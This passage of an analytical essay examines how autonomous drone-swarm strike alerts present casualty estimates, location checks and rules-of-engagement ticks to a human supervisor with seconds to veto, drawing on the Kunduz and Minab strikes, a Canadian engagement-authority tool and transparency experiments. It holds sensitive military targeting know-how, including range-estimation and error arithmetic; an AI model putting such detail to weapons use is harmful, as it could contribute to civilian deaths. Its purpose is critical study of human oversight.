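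The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that level 5 estimates must never appear as a precise "casualty count", and they require that the commander hear the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind any steps to reduce harm. An alert that shows only "2" gives a precise count and leaves out that information.

### Can a number settle proportionality?

Proportionality weighs civilian harm against military advantage, and these have no common unit. The same estimate of two casualties might be acceptable if the launcher is about to fire on a crowded town, but excessive if it has broken down and run out of rockets. Damage to civilian property also counts in the legal comparison, so destroying a village's only water pump matters even if nobody is hurt.

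A numerical limit can also turn into a permission. A commander with a cutoff of ten may stop asking whether nine is excessive, though the law still requires that judgment. Military doctrine largely accepts that the estimate alone can't determine the decision. Under the 2015 instruction, it is one input among many, and other factors may outweigh it. Doctrine from CICDE (2014), the French forces' joint doctrine centre, calls the method "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework".

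A common number may be better than none, because without one, two supervisors looking at the same farmhouse could guess very differently, and someone who had just lost friends in a rocket attack might guess low. According to the instruction, a consistent method reduces confusion and gives commanders a shared standard. Sarah Holewinski, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights before joining Human Rights Watch, told Defense Daily that the cutoff value is a "forcing mechanism", because setting one makes officials discuss which civilian casualties are acceptable when they enter a conflict.

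Her argument is strong for decisions that commanders make before launch, when they have time to discuss what a launcher is worth and how much harm destroying it could justify. It is much weaker for a supervisor who has ten seconds to decide. Consistency also has limited value while nobody publishes how accurate the estimates are, because a shared method repeats its errors wherever it is used.

It is better for the commander to set the limit in advance, perhaps at zero for a swarm operating without individual approval, and for the supervisor to check whether the facts still fit it. Two seconds is enough time for a person to notice a child walking towards the truck, but not to weigh lives against military advantage. Supervisors may need explicit permission to act on what they notice. The 2015 instruction says the estimate should not be the sole justification for delaying fire on a lawful target,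 and supervisors who have learned this rule may hesitate to veto a strike because of the estimate.

### Three ways to show expected harm

Take the moving truck and the farmhouse again. The alert could show the estimate in at least three ways.

| Display | What appears | What the supervisor can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 2 | Nothing | The range and the reason for it |
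| Range with its main assumption | 2–6, depends where truck stops | Where the truck is heading | Anyone the software missed |
| Circle over the live image | A ring around the truck that takes in the house | Who and what is inside the ring | People indoors |

The range is five words long and the single figure is one, so at four words a second the range takes the supervisor an extra second to read. That is a large part of the 3.25 seconds left for looking at the picture and deciding, but the range and its assumption give the supervisor a reason to look at something in particular. A wide range without its assumption would be worse than the single figure, because it would take longer to read and give the supervisor nothing to look for.

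The circle is the most promising of the three because it shows the passers-by whom the written method omits. But the alert would have to show the wide view at full size and mark every person the software finds. With a radius of 25 metres and the same camera at 200 metres, if the software shrinks the whole frame to 300 pixels, the circle is about 156 pixels across and a bystander is less than two pixels wide. In a crop 15 metres wide, the circle lies entirely outside the picture. A hard edge may also mislead, since someone just outside it can still face nearly a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. A band that fades outwards would show the risk more accurately.

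For moving targets, the instruction allows analysts to measure the radius from the houses along the route instead of from the target. An explosion inside one of these zones would endanger the house. On a live image, the zones would stay fixed to the ground while the truck moved, so the supervisor could see at a glance whether the truck was about to enter one.

The closest thing to a user test of the single figure is the student experiment on confidence labels, where the extra line didn't help people catch wrong advice. Those students saw no casualty figures, ranges or danger circles. The case for the circle therefore depends on what people should be able to check in the time available. Before relying on it, an army would need to measure how often real supervisors catch errors when using it.

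None of the three would save the driver of the truck carrying pipes, because all of them leave the people in the target out of the count. Adding "if military" after "none" would state the condition, but supervisors would soon stop reading words that appear on every such alert. A more useful line would count everyone the software detected inside the circle, including the target's occupants, and show how it classed them, for example "1, counted as crew". That line takes one second to read, shows a person where the original alert showed none, and makes clear that the driver's status comes from the software's label for the truck.

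## The location check

A danger circle is useful only if its centre is in the right place. The swarm has to estimate the truck's position to place that centre, and the alert's location line, "inside permitted area", depends on the same estimate.

### The comparisons behind one line

Before launch, a commander draws the permitted area on a map as a polygon. Software can test whether the truck is inside by extending a line from the truck to a point well outside the area and counting how many times the line crosses the boundary. An odd number means the truck is inside. The software then runs a similar test for each place on the no-strike list, usually with a margin around it, and measures the distance from the truck to the last reported position of each friendly unit.

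The first test can fail safely, because a truck outside the area gets no alert. The other two are dangerous because they pass whenever the data is missing. If the map shows no protected place near the truck, the truck may be in an empty field or beside an unrecorded clinic. A friendly patrol that last reported five minutes ago could have walked 420 metres since then. Near Basra in 2003, a controller made this kind of error when telling two American pilots that no friendly forces were nearby.

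### How a drone works out where a target is

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), an account by a Swedish company that makes AI for drones, describes one method. The software starts from the real size of the kind of object it has recognised and works out how far away the object must be to look as small as it does. For the invented camera used earlier, with four pixels per milliradian, the formula is

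R = 4 × H ÷ p

where R is the distance in kilometres, H is the object's assumed height in metres, and p is its height in pixels. A two-metre truck that fills 40 pixels is 200 metres away. If the software draws the box one pixel too tall, the estimate is five metres short. At one kilometre, where the truck fills only eight pixels, the same slip makes the estimate 111 metres short.

The software also needs the drone's position and the camera's direction. At one kilometre, a one-degree error in direction moves the target's reported location 17 metres sideways. If jamming shifts the drone's satellite position by 20 metres, every target it reports shifts too. This problem is common enough that Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, funded a project to locate targets from drone video without satellite positioning (*Efficient drone missions over the transparent battlefield*).

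Averaging many frames reduces errors that fall in different directions, but not an error that is the same in every frame, such as a wrong assumption about height. Scaleout reports that single frames in its field tests were off by 0.5 to 5 per cent, but a running average that gave more weight to detections with higher confidence scores came within one or two metres of the target's true position.

In the truck example, if the swarm uses this method and assumes that a rocket launcher is 2.5 metres tall, it will place the two-metre civilian truck at 250 metres instead of 200. The location line would then depend on the classifier's label, like most of the rest of the alert. Using a laser rangefinder or calculating where the camera's line of sight meets the ground avoids this.

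### Twenty metres from a school wall

Suppose the truck has stopped near a school, and the software puts it 12 metres outside the wall. In 90 per cent of cases, the true position is within 20 metres of the software's estimate. Within that radius, the truck could be anywhere from eight metres inside the school grounds to 32 metres outside the wall. The alert would read "clear" in either case, because the software compared only its best estimate with the boundary.

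The chance that the truck is inside depends on the distance from the wall. The figures below assume that the wall is long and straight, and that location errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction.

| Estimated distance outside the wall | Chance that the truck is inside |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 50% |
| 5 m | 30% |
| 12 m | 10% |
| 20 m | 2% |
| 30 m | Less than 0.1% |

To keep the chance below 1 per cent, the software would have to reject any target less than about 22 metres from the wall, and add the effects radius to that distance.

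The supervisor may be able to see which side of the wall the truck is on. If both appear in the same picture, an error in the drone's position doesn't change the answer. The picture has to be wide enough to show both, though. A crop 15 metres wide and centred on the truck would leave out a wall 12 metres away.

Designers can also show the position error by drawing the school's mapped boundary over the live picture. If the drone's position is off by 20 metres, then from 200 metres away the drawn boundary will miss the real wall by as much as a fifth of the picture's width. Most people would notice that faster than they could read a line of text about satellite reception.

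### A map that people drew

In January 2026, a small BAE Systems drone running Scaleout's software flew over a snowy test range in Sweden. It found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a September TechRadar report, says people set the mission's limits, started it with a button and kept a pilot on standby, who wasn't needed. The TechRadar report, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026), notes that the drone relied on a map that people had drawn.

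The map limited where the drone could choose a target, but the software chose among the objects inside that area. Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a screen from Scaleout's demonstration that showed an abbreviation for the vehicle and an 89 per cent probability, after which the weapon fired automatically. A boundary can't correct that kind of label if it is wrong, because the truck carrying pipes is also inside the permitted area.

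Scaleout's own account describes a different aircraft and different target types, so it may concern another flight, but it explains how such a choice works. A weighted formula ranks everything the drone has detected, and a higher-ranking object that comes into view can replace the current target without operator action. If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and searches again. In a swarm with a veto, either event could leave the supervisor looking at one vehicle while the drone attacks another. The swarm should therefore repeat the location check and send a new alert whenever the target changes, and repeat the check just before the point of no return.

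A tight boundary can still make the classifier's identifications more reliable by changing the base rate. Suppose a district has 10 launchers among its 2,000 trucks, and the commander limits the swarm to a forest with 8 launchers and 72 other trucks. The share of launchers rises from one in 200 to one in ten. On the earlier assumptions, the chance that a truck with a score of 0.92 is a launcher then rises from 5 to 56 per cent. However, the swarm can't strike the two launchers outside the forest, and a 44 per cent chance that the target is not a launcher is still far too high for a strike without further evidence.

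When a geographic boundary is the only limit on what drones may attack, whoever chooses the area in effect chooses the targets. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report that a Ukrainian manufacturer sent ten quadcopters towards the front line near Bakhmut two years earlier with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. In *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, from Norway's defence research institute (FFI), an expert imagines a more cautious use, in which the operator asks a swarm to find all enemy targets in an area and then decides what should happen to them.

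### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that belonged to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The crew fired 211 shells and killed at least 42 people, according to *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016), a news report on the military's investigation. The intended target was a building about 400 metres away that the Taliban were thought to control.

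The American troops who called in the strike could not see that building. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette* explains that they had to rely on a description from the Afghan force they were supporting. Their controller also sent coordinates to the gunship, but the crew member operating the camera found an open field there. The crew then looked for something that fitted the description and settled on a large complex 300 metres away, which was the hospital.

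A summary by US Central Command (CENTCOM) confirms that MSF had given the US government the right coordinates and that the military had entered them correctly in its no-strike database. But the crew had no access to the no-strike list during the flight. A swarm could fail in the same way if technicians loaded an old copy of the list before launch, or if they loaded none and the software treated the target as unprotected because the list was empty.

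The crew had a second chance to notice the mistake. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, told reporters in November 2015 that the gunship had moved away after a missile threat and that the distance made its targeting less accurate. When the gunship moved closer again, the coordinates led to the intended building, but the crew kept relying on the description.

A program could have detected this conflict with simple arithmetic. If two estimates of a target's position each have an error of 20 metres, their combined error is √(20² + 20²), or about 28 metres. A gap of 300 metres is over ten times that, so the two estimates almost certainly refer to different places. Neither is reliable until someone finds out which is wrong. Appearance was poor evidence here because, as CENTCOM acknowledged, the hospital "generally matched" the target's description. MSF later asked what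 that description had been and whether any forces on the ground could see the real target.

### Minab, 2026

In Kunduz the crew attacked a different place from the one the coordinates indicated, whereas in Minab, Iran, the coordinates themselves appear to have pointed to a school.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reports that at least 175 people died, most of them children. President Trump suggested that Iran could be to blame, but officials told several news organisations that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

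The main explanation is well corroborated, but its sources spoke anonymously. According to The New York Times (2026), officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The school building had once belonged to the Iranian naval base next door, which US forces were attacking. KEYT carried a CNN report in which two sources gave the same account and said the old data "contributed to the mistake". The agency declined to comment on an open investigation.

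The age of the data is less certain. Ground News' *Initial Pentagon findings suggest ‘targeting mistake’ led to U.S. missile strike*, a summary of press coverage, reports that a fence was built between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, and that nobody checked the target against newer imagery. If so, the record was about a decade or more out of date. The 2015 collateral damage instruction required a warning when imagery was more than 90 days old.

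Other claims remain allegations:

- Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to verify old intelligence, for the sake of speed, even though the warnings were built into the targeting software. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed this in July.
- Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) attributes its account to officials involved in the inquiry, but Press TV is an Iranian state outlet.

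The role of AI is not established either. The Washington Post interviewed people familiar with the use of AI in the Iran operations and reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list (carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An outdated record can mislead either an officer or a program, so the error doesn't show which of them relied on it. A human signature on the target wouldn't prove that a person was in control, as a witness told the congressional hearing that Oliverio covered.

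The Pentagon's report could answer some of this. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold it until after the November elections. As of early December, no public version can be found. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the reported findings already show a violation of the laws of war, because the military did not take all feasible precautions.

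If the reported explanation is right, a better position estimate would not have saved the school, because the missile went where the officers sent it. An error circle would have been small and reassuring, and a check against the old record would have placed the target inside a military base.

### What the alert should show

"Inside permitted area" appears on every alert, as does "all checks passed", but the details of the location check vary and can help the supervisor. For the truck near the school, an improved display might show the following, with invented values.

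| Item | On the alert | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Map beside a wide image | Wall to the left of the truck in both | A camera pointing at the wrong place |
| Error circle | 20 m, crosses the wall | A target that may be on protected ground |
| Nearest protected place | School, 12 m | People within reach of the warhead |
| Last check of the school's record | March 2014 | A place whose use or boundary may have changed |
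| Conflict between sources | Two drones' positions differ by 60 m | Jamming, or two different trucks |

The date has to be the day someone last confirmed what the place was. A swarm could download the whole no-strike list this morning and still receive an entry that nobody has checked for ten years. If the swarm is using a record of the target itself, that record needs a date too, because the outdated record in Minab was reportedly the one that marked the building as part of the base.

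Nobody can study all five items in ten seconds, and the allegation about ignored warnings suggests that a date on a screen may not be enough even when people have longer. Most of the checking should therefore happen before the alert. If the error circle touches a protected boundary, an important record is too old, or two positions differ by more than their combined error, the software can keep the drone circling until a person resolves the problem. A commander would lose some real targets this way, especially near towns, where protected places are close together and buildings interfere with satellite signals.

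The supervisor should spend the available seconds checking whether the place in the picture looks like the place on the map, since software is worst at this comparison. The alert should show both with north pointing the same way and the same wall or road junction visible in each. In Kunduz, a crew member noticed that the coordinates led to a field, so people can make this comparison when they have both in front of them. They also need an easy way to act on a mismatch, such as the control that sends the drone round again.

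The map is the natural place to display reports from outside the swarm. It would not identify the pipes on the truck, but a marker reading "water main works, reported today" 50 metres up the road would give the supervisor evidence that did not come from the classifier.

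## Rules-of-engagement checks

Even if the map marked the water main, the truck alert would show "all passed" for the rules of engagement. That line covers both rules that a program can test against a record and rules that require a judgement about what a person is doing and why.

### Rules that a program can test

Some rules only require the software to compare two recorded facts.

| Rule | What the software compares | How a pass can still be wrong |
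|---|---|---|
| Area | The truck's estimated position and the permitted area | The position or the map is wrong |
| Time | The clock and the hours the commander set | The orders changed after launch |
| Weapon type | The drone's warhead and the approved list | Someone recorded the wrong warhead |
| Permission received | A signed message and the attack it covers | The message was about another truck |

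A program can apply the time limit on engagements in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 once someone has turned the commander's intentions into a number of minutes.

Software can only partly check whether an officer has given permission to engage a target. It can confirm that an authorised officer sent a message about target 14, but if the swarm loses target 14 behind some trees and then gives the same number to a different truck, the check still passes. The software also can't establish what the officer looked at before agreeing.

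### Rules that need interpretation

Other rules cannot be checked against a record. Hostile intent means that someone is about to attack, which an observer has to infer from behaviour. Positive identification requires enough certainty that the target is lawful, and people have to decide how much is enough. Whether a precaution is feasible depends on what else the attacker could have done in the time available.

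A designer who wants the software to check these rules has to replace each one with something measurable.

| Rule | What software might test instead | What that test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile intent | The vehicle is driving fast towards friendly troops | A driver who is lost or fleeing |
| Positive identification | The confidence score is above 0.9 | Lookalikes, and how rare launchers are here |
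| Feasible precautions | Two drones have viewed the target | Whether another circuit would have settled the doubt |

Software can run all three tests reliably, but each replaces the original rule with a different requirement. *TellOnce* (2026), a paper on making AI coding assistants follow corrections in later tasks, warns against this substitution. A check must keep the rule's meaning, scope and exceptions, even if another requirement would be easier to verify.

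*TellOnce* sorts rules by how they can be checked. Ordinary code checks the simple ones, and a language model uses relevant evidence to check those that need interpretation. If a rule is clear but no check proves reliable, the assistant still receives it as guidance, but nothing checks it automatically. An ambiguous rule stays switched off. To test each check, the system generates examples that comply with the rule, break it or fall outside it. A separate model call labels them without seeing the expected answers, and the check goes live only if every result matches.

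A swarm's designers could use this procedure. If their examples for positive identification included trucks carrying pipes, the test "score above 0.9" would probably fail, and they would have to leave that box for a person to fill in. But the procedure can miss a flawed test if no one thinks to include such examples.

Lawyers and engineers have also proposed turning legal rules into software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes legal instruments that a computer evaluates each time an AI agent acts. Their definition of an agent includes autonomous weapons, and they treat a military mission plan as one such instrument. They too discuss deterministic clauses separately from clauses that need "semantic evaluation", an assessment of what the words cover.

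The wording of a rule doesn't always show whether checking it depends on the classifier's label. Even a check that a target is "inside the permitted area" can depend on the label, if the software used it to estimate the target's distance. A rule that allows a certain warhead only against military vehicles can also depend on it. Designers should therefore sort checks by the evidence each one uses.

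People also misapply the interpretive rules. The team in Kabul took eight hours to reach a wrong conclusion about a white Corolla. But a colleague can ask a person why they are sure, while a supervisor who sees only a tick on a screen can't question the reasoning behind it.

According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), reviewers conducting the legal review of a new weapon consider whether it needs its own training or rules of engagement. They could recommend a rule that a classifier's label alone is never enough for positive identification.

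### How an inference becomes a tick

Weapon-control software eventually needs a yes or a no. If the threshold is 0.9, scores of 0.92 and 0.9999 both pass, and the display marks each with the same tick it uses for a correct clock reading.

In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026), language models directed drones and ground robots around four gates at a simulated military checkpoint. A single file held both kinds of rule, including an instruction to verify the identity of a vehicle's occupants and one to protect a restricted zone. One model planned each response, and a "judge" then returned either Success or Failure with a short explanation. The best of four models succeeded in all ten missions and took 4.17 seconds on average. The missions were about guarding gates, and the planned response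 to an unauthorised vehicle was a warning.

A supervisor who saw only "Success" would miss several weaknesses. For each mission, the software retrieved the three rules whose wording best matched the command, so a relevant rule that was worded differently might never reach the planner. The judge was the same model as the planner with different instructions, so both could easily make the same mistake.

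The judge could also pass plans that broke rules needing no interpretation. One command was to send everything to the east gate, although every gate had to keep at least one drone or robot. Solanki and colleagues explain that the judge could still accept a plan that broke this rule if it rated the gates as adequately watched overall. A few lines of code could have counted the machines at each gate instead. One model succeeded in 80 per cent of missions according to the judge, but 70 per cent under strict scoring.

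A row of ticks also makes the overall result look more reliable than it is. Suppose an alert shows eight passed checks. Seven test recorded facts, and each is 99.9 per cent likely to be right. The eighth is positive identification, which has a score of 0.92 but is only 56 per cent likely to be right, because only one truck in ten in this district is a launcher. If the errors are independent, the chance that all eight are right is 0.999⁷ × 0.56, or just under 56 per cent, so the seven reliable checks don't make up for the weak one.

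### The Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement

The most fully documented display of this kind is the Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement. Defence Research and Development Canada (DRDC), the Canadian military's research agency, built it for crews who operate a large armed drone from the ground. *IMPACTS* (Hou, Ho and Dunwoody, 2021) traces the tool to trials in which crews lost track of the situation and failed their missions.

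In one of these trials, in January 2015, two crews flew a simulated mission over a coastal city where insurgents were threatening a Canadian consulate. The participants had at least a year's experience in their roles, but only a day of training on the simulator. One crew struck a target without considering the rules of engagement or the law of armed conflict. They didn't check for collateral damage beforehand or assess the damage afterwards. At another point they were watching a fighter jet's target when attackers hit the convoy they were supposed to protect. Participants suggested a shared screen showing which permissions an attack needed and which the crew already had.

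These crews had left out steps, and a checklist is a good remedy for that. But in the truck alert, the software completes every step and gets one wrong.

#### From identification to release

The tool is mainly used in operations where a crew watches a person of interest over time, identifies them and then attacks. Its ten steps cover the following work.

| Work | What completes it |
|---|---|
| Positively identify the target | The crew fills in a checklist and the commander confirms it |
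| First request: permission to use force | A higher authority agrees |
| Estimate collateral damage and plan the attack, in parallel | The crew and software finish both |
| Second request: permission to release the weapon | The higher authority agrees again |
| Mark the target with a laser, if the weapon needs it | The crew does so |
| Release the weapon | The crew does so after every earlier step |

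Throughout, somebody has to keep the target in sight.

The two requests go to the tasking authority, an official outside the crew, who can open the completed checklist before answering. If an item is missing or inadequate, the authority can flag it, refuse the request and explain how to fix it. Firing requires the authority's approval, so nobody fires if the authority doesn't respond. The checklist can still mislead the authority, because it comes from the crew whose judgement the authority is reviewing.

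The status board at the centre of the tool shows completed and uncompleted steps in different colours. An early design used large blocks of colour that people could read from across a room, with a time stamp on each finished step. The full screen puts the board alongside:

- what the crew must do to reach the next step;
- a map centred on the target;
- the sensor feed;
- the rules of engagement in force;
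- a summary of the crew's text chat.

Crew members can click an item to see more detail. The display varies by user. For example, only the crew commander can send the two requests, and the shared board accepts no input.

The tool also changes the checklist to suit the mission. If troops come under fire while the crew is watching a suspect, the steps and the applicable rules change. The tool can detect this itself or let the crew change the rules by hand. This saves time, but a mistake would be hard to notice because a strike could pass every check on the wrong list.

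#### Refusing to fire

When someone orders a lethal attack, the tool gathers information about the target area, the available weapons and the applicable rules, then checks the collateral damage estimate against those rules. If the attack doesn't comply, the tool blocks the launch and offers the tasking authority an alternative, such as a non-lethal response.

The refusal guards against a crew that skips a step or fires without permission, but not against a check that passes when it should fail. In the truck example, a tool given "rocket launcher" as an established fact would not refuse.

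Hou and colleagues write that the operator doesn't need to know how this process works in detail. They draw on a distinction between explanations that assure people they are protected and explanations that show how a system works, and they acknowledge that the second kind is better for explaining AI decisions. Assurance may be enough for a crew that wants to know whether the safeguard is on, but a supervisor looking for a reason to veto needs to know what the identification was based on.

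#### Minutes or hours

Hou and colleagues say the process might take "many minutes or hours". In that time a crew member can open the details, compare them with the video and ask a colleague. A swarm supervisor with ten seconds can't use the tool this way, because a 60-word detail panel would take 15 seconds to read at four words a second, and the drone would strike before the supervisor finished.

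The tool's developers recognised that it would not suit every attack, and thought radio and chat might sometimes work better when a target needs a near-instant response. They also warned that crews could come to depend on its cues and hesitate to act on something they had noticed but the system had not flagged.

The bigger difference is who fills in the checklist. In the Canadian design, a tick beside positive identification means that the crew looked at the evidence and a commander confirmed their answer. If a swarm's designers copied the board but let the classifier tick that box, the same tick would no longer mean that a person had judged the evidence.

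### The test at Autonomous Warrior 2018

In November 2018, Australia hosted Autonomous Warrior, an exercise in which allied countries tried out ways for one person to control many uncrewed vehicles. The Canadian tool was part of a larger control system. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system combined 22 components from 14 organisations and let a single operator manage 17 vehicles, six of them real.

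Seven military experts watched an experienced operator handle six live trials involving smuggling, the protection of a unit and an attack on a base. The experts also took turns at the controls in seven simulated trials, each an hour long with 35 tasks. They rated the whole system from 1 to 7 on qualities such as reliability, predictability and safety.

Four of the seven experts named the Authority Pathway among the system's top three strengths. One comment was that it "takes a lot of stress away from the operator", and another was that it "doesn't let you inadvertently engage before you have permission", the problem DRDC had set out to solve. The experts also praised how clearly it showed the stage an attack had reached.

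This is useful evidence that experienced people found the tool clear and wanted it, but the published results don't report whether anyone caught an incorrect check, so they don't show that users could spot one. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise was too complex to assess each technology separately on each measure. They conclude that the tool reduces engagement times and errors but give no figures for either.

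Results for the whole system have the same gap. Pongracic and colleagues list weapon engagement accuracy as a measure but give no result for it. They report that operators completed over 92 per cent of the mission on average and took about 100 seconds to respond to an intruder. That is about ten times the truck's veto window, although responding may involve more than pressing a button. Operators also dropped some less important tasks when they were busy.

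The comment about stress may mean that operators felt calmer because they no longer had to remember every step, which would leave them more attention for the target. Or they may have felt calmer because they took the ticks as proof that someone or something else had checked the target. The published comments don't show which.

Researchers could test whether users catch errors by mixing ordinary attacks with some in which the positive identification box was ticked but the identification was wrong, then counting how many of the wrong ones users stopped. If users stopped 24 of 40, the catch rate would be 60 per cent, give or take about 15 points. The researchers would also need to count how many valid attacks users vetoed, since a user who rejected everything would catch all 40 errors.

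#### Later work

Later publications have mostly focused on the trust model behind the tool, a list of seven qualities that DRDC researchers think a machine needs for people to trust it. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Frontiers of Brain-Inspired Autonomous Systems*, described the model as validated in large military exercises. That claim is stronger than the one in the 2021 paper, which says the 2018 exercise assessed the model only indirectly and calls for direct trials.

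*Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis* (Hou, 2024) turned the model into requirements for a system that continuously evaluates and adjusts people's trust in AI. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) applied the model to about 200 hours of tests of a small aeroplane that can taxi, take off, fly and land by itself. Pilots and engineers reviewed the recordings and estimated how much they had trusted the aircraft at each stage. Neither paper fills the gap left by the 2018 exercise, and no public report of a separate test of the weapon tool can be found.

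### Showing the one rule that rests on an inference

A swarm could show its rule checks as a list of passes, as the Canadian board shows its steps. It could also leave out the routine passes and name the one that depends on an inference. For the truck, the two displays might look like this:

| Display | On the truck alert (invented) | Words |
|---|---|---|
| List of passes | Area, time, weapon, permission, category, positive identification, hostile intent, precautions: each with a tick | 10 |
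| Named inference | Launcher: classifier only, check tubes | 5 |

A supervisor who skips the labels on the original alert and reads "all passed" has 3.25 seconds left to look at the picture and decide. Replacing "all passed" with the full list of checks would leave 1.25 seconds. Naming the inference instead would leave 2.5 seconds and direct the supervisor to the part of the picture that matters.

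#### Finding the inference

Software could find which checks depend on the classifier's label by changing the label and running the checks again. The second most likely label for the truck was "civilian truck", so the software would substitute that and compare the results.

| Check | Labelled "rocket launcher" | Labelled "civilian truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Pass | Pass |
| Time | Pass | Pass |
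| Weapon type | Pass | Pass |
| Permission received | Pass | Fail, as it covers only launchers |
| Permitted category | Pass | Fail |
| Positive identification | Pass | Fail |
| Expected civilian harm | None | The driver |

Four of the seven results change when the label changes. The computer could run this comparison almost instantly, and the supervisor would need to see only the line it produces, not the table.

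The method tests only alternatives on the classifier's list, and it would miss a record that is wrong for reasons unrelated to the label. In Minab, the reported error was in an old record of what a building was, so a display that hid every "factual" check could have hidden the relevant one. The alert needs separate warnings for old records and doubtful positions.

#### Making the line informative

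The words "classifier only" would be as uninformative as "all passed" if they appeared on every alert. The line is informative when its wording can vary between alerts, for example by reading "Launcher: patrol saw it fire" on another.

Suppose a source outside the swarm has confirmed 60 per cent of the real launchers that trigger alerts and wrongly confirmed 5 per cent of the civilian trucks that do. If the source has confirmed this target, the chance that the truck is a launcher rises from 56 to 94 per cent. If the alert is marked "classifier only", the chance falls to 35 per cent. These figures assume that the outside source and the classifier don't tend to make the same mistakes. That would be untrue if the patrol had just repeated what the swarm reported.

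Little evidence yet shows how people would use such a line. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre, notes that people assume on-screen AI labels will reduce battlefield errors, but little empirical evidence supports this. An army should test both displays with planted errors before choosing between them.

The same information could decide what the swarm does when the supervisor doesn't respond. The swarm could attack unless vetoed only when it has outside confirmation of the target, and wait for approval when positive identification rests on the classifier alone. On the assumed figures, it would wait for approval for 40 per cent of the real launchers that trigger alerts, and some would escape. It would also wait for 95 per cent of the civilian trucks, probably including the one with the pipes.

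## Reasons, doubts and layout

The line "Launcher: classifier only, check tubes" gives the source of the identification and a place to look, but not what led the classifier to its answer or what might count against that answer. Psychologists have run many experiments on whether adding such information helps. They use the term "transparency" for how much a display shows of a machine's plan, reasons, predictions and doubts.

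### Three levels of transparency

The US Army Research Laboratory's Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model divides this information into three levels. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) adapted the model from Mica Endsley's theory that people follow a changing scene by noticing its elements, working out what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next.

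Level 1 covers the machine's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers the outcome it predicts, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those predictions. For the truck, one line at each level might read as follows.

| Level | Content | One-line alert (invented) | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the swarm is doing | Drone 4 will strike rocket launcher | 1.5 s |
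| 2 | Why | Long tubes on back, seen from above | 1.75 s |
| 3 | Predicted outcome and doubt | One crew member dies; could be civilian truck | 2 s |

The first line states the classifier's conclusion as fact. The second lets the supervisor notice how weak the reason is, since pipes seen from above are also long tubes. The third gives the other possibility. Reading all three takes 5.25 of the seven usable seconds, which leaves 1.75 to look at the picture and decide.

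Chen and colleagues suggest that levels 1 and 3 may be enough when time is short. For the truck, that would work only if level 3 included the doubt about the label. A prediction such as "launcher destroyed, no civilian harm" assumes that the label is right, so dropping level 2 would remove the only line that could show it was wrong.

Chen and colleagues intend the model to help people accept good advice and override bad advice, not to make them trust machines more. If a machine is unreliable, they argue, a transparent display should lower trust in it.

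### Experiments with added reasons

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a program recommended one plan and offered a second. Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays, and the program recommended the wrong plan in three of every eight.

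*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, describes the displays. The basic one showed only the plans. The second added the program's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and capabilities, in a text box and a diagram. The third added doubts, such as a note that fog might affect speed in unknown ways. Participants accepted 87 per cent of the correct recommendations when they saw the reasons, 11 percentage points more than with the basic display. Adding the doubts raised this to only 89 per cent. Mercado and colleagues found that performance improved with transparency, while workload and response time did not increase.

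These percentages are for correct advice, so they are relevant to false vetoes rather than the catch rate. When the program was wrong, it had missed outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, and participants received messages containing this kind of information during the task. A person who knows something the machine doesn't can easily see what its reasons leave out. The truck's supervisor would have that knowledge only after hearing about the water main.

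According to Bhaskara, participants in this experiment reported more trust only when the display showed the program's uncertainty, although the program was wrong equally often with every display.

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar set of displays in a simulated base defence. Participants performed better with more transparency, and their trust matched the program's reliability more closely. They did not report a significantly higher workload, but they took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read. Stowers and colleagues consider this delay minor, but it could be a serious problem in a ten-second window.

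Users may dislike a display that helps them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which evaluated another interface for managing uncrewed vehicles, found that performance rose when the interface showed uncertainty, but the interface seemed to become less usable. If an army chose its alert by asking operators which version they preferred, it could end up with one that leaves out uncertainty.

#### When checking has a price

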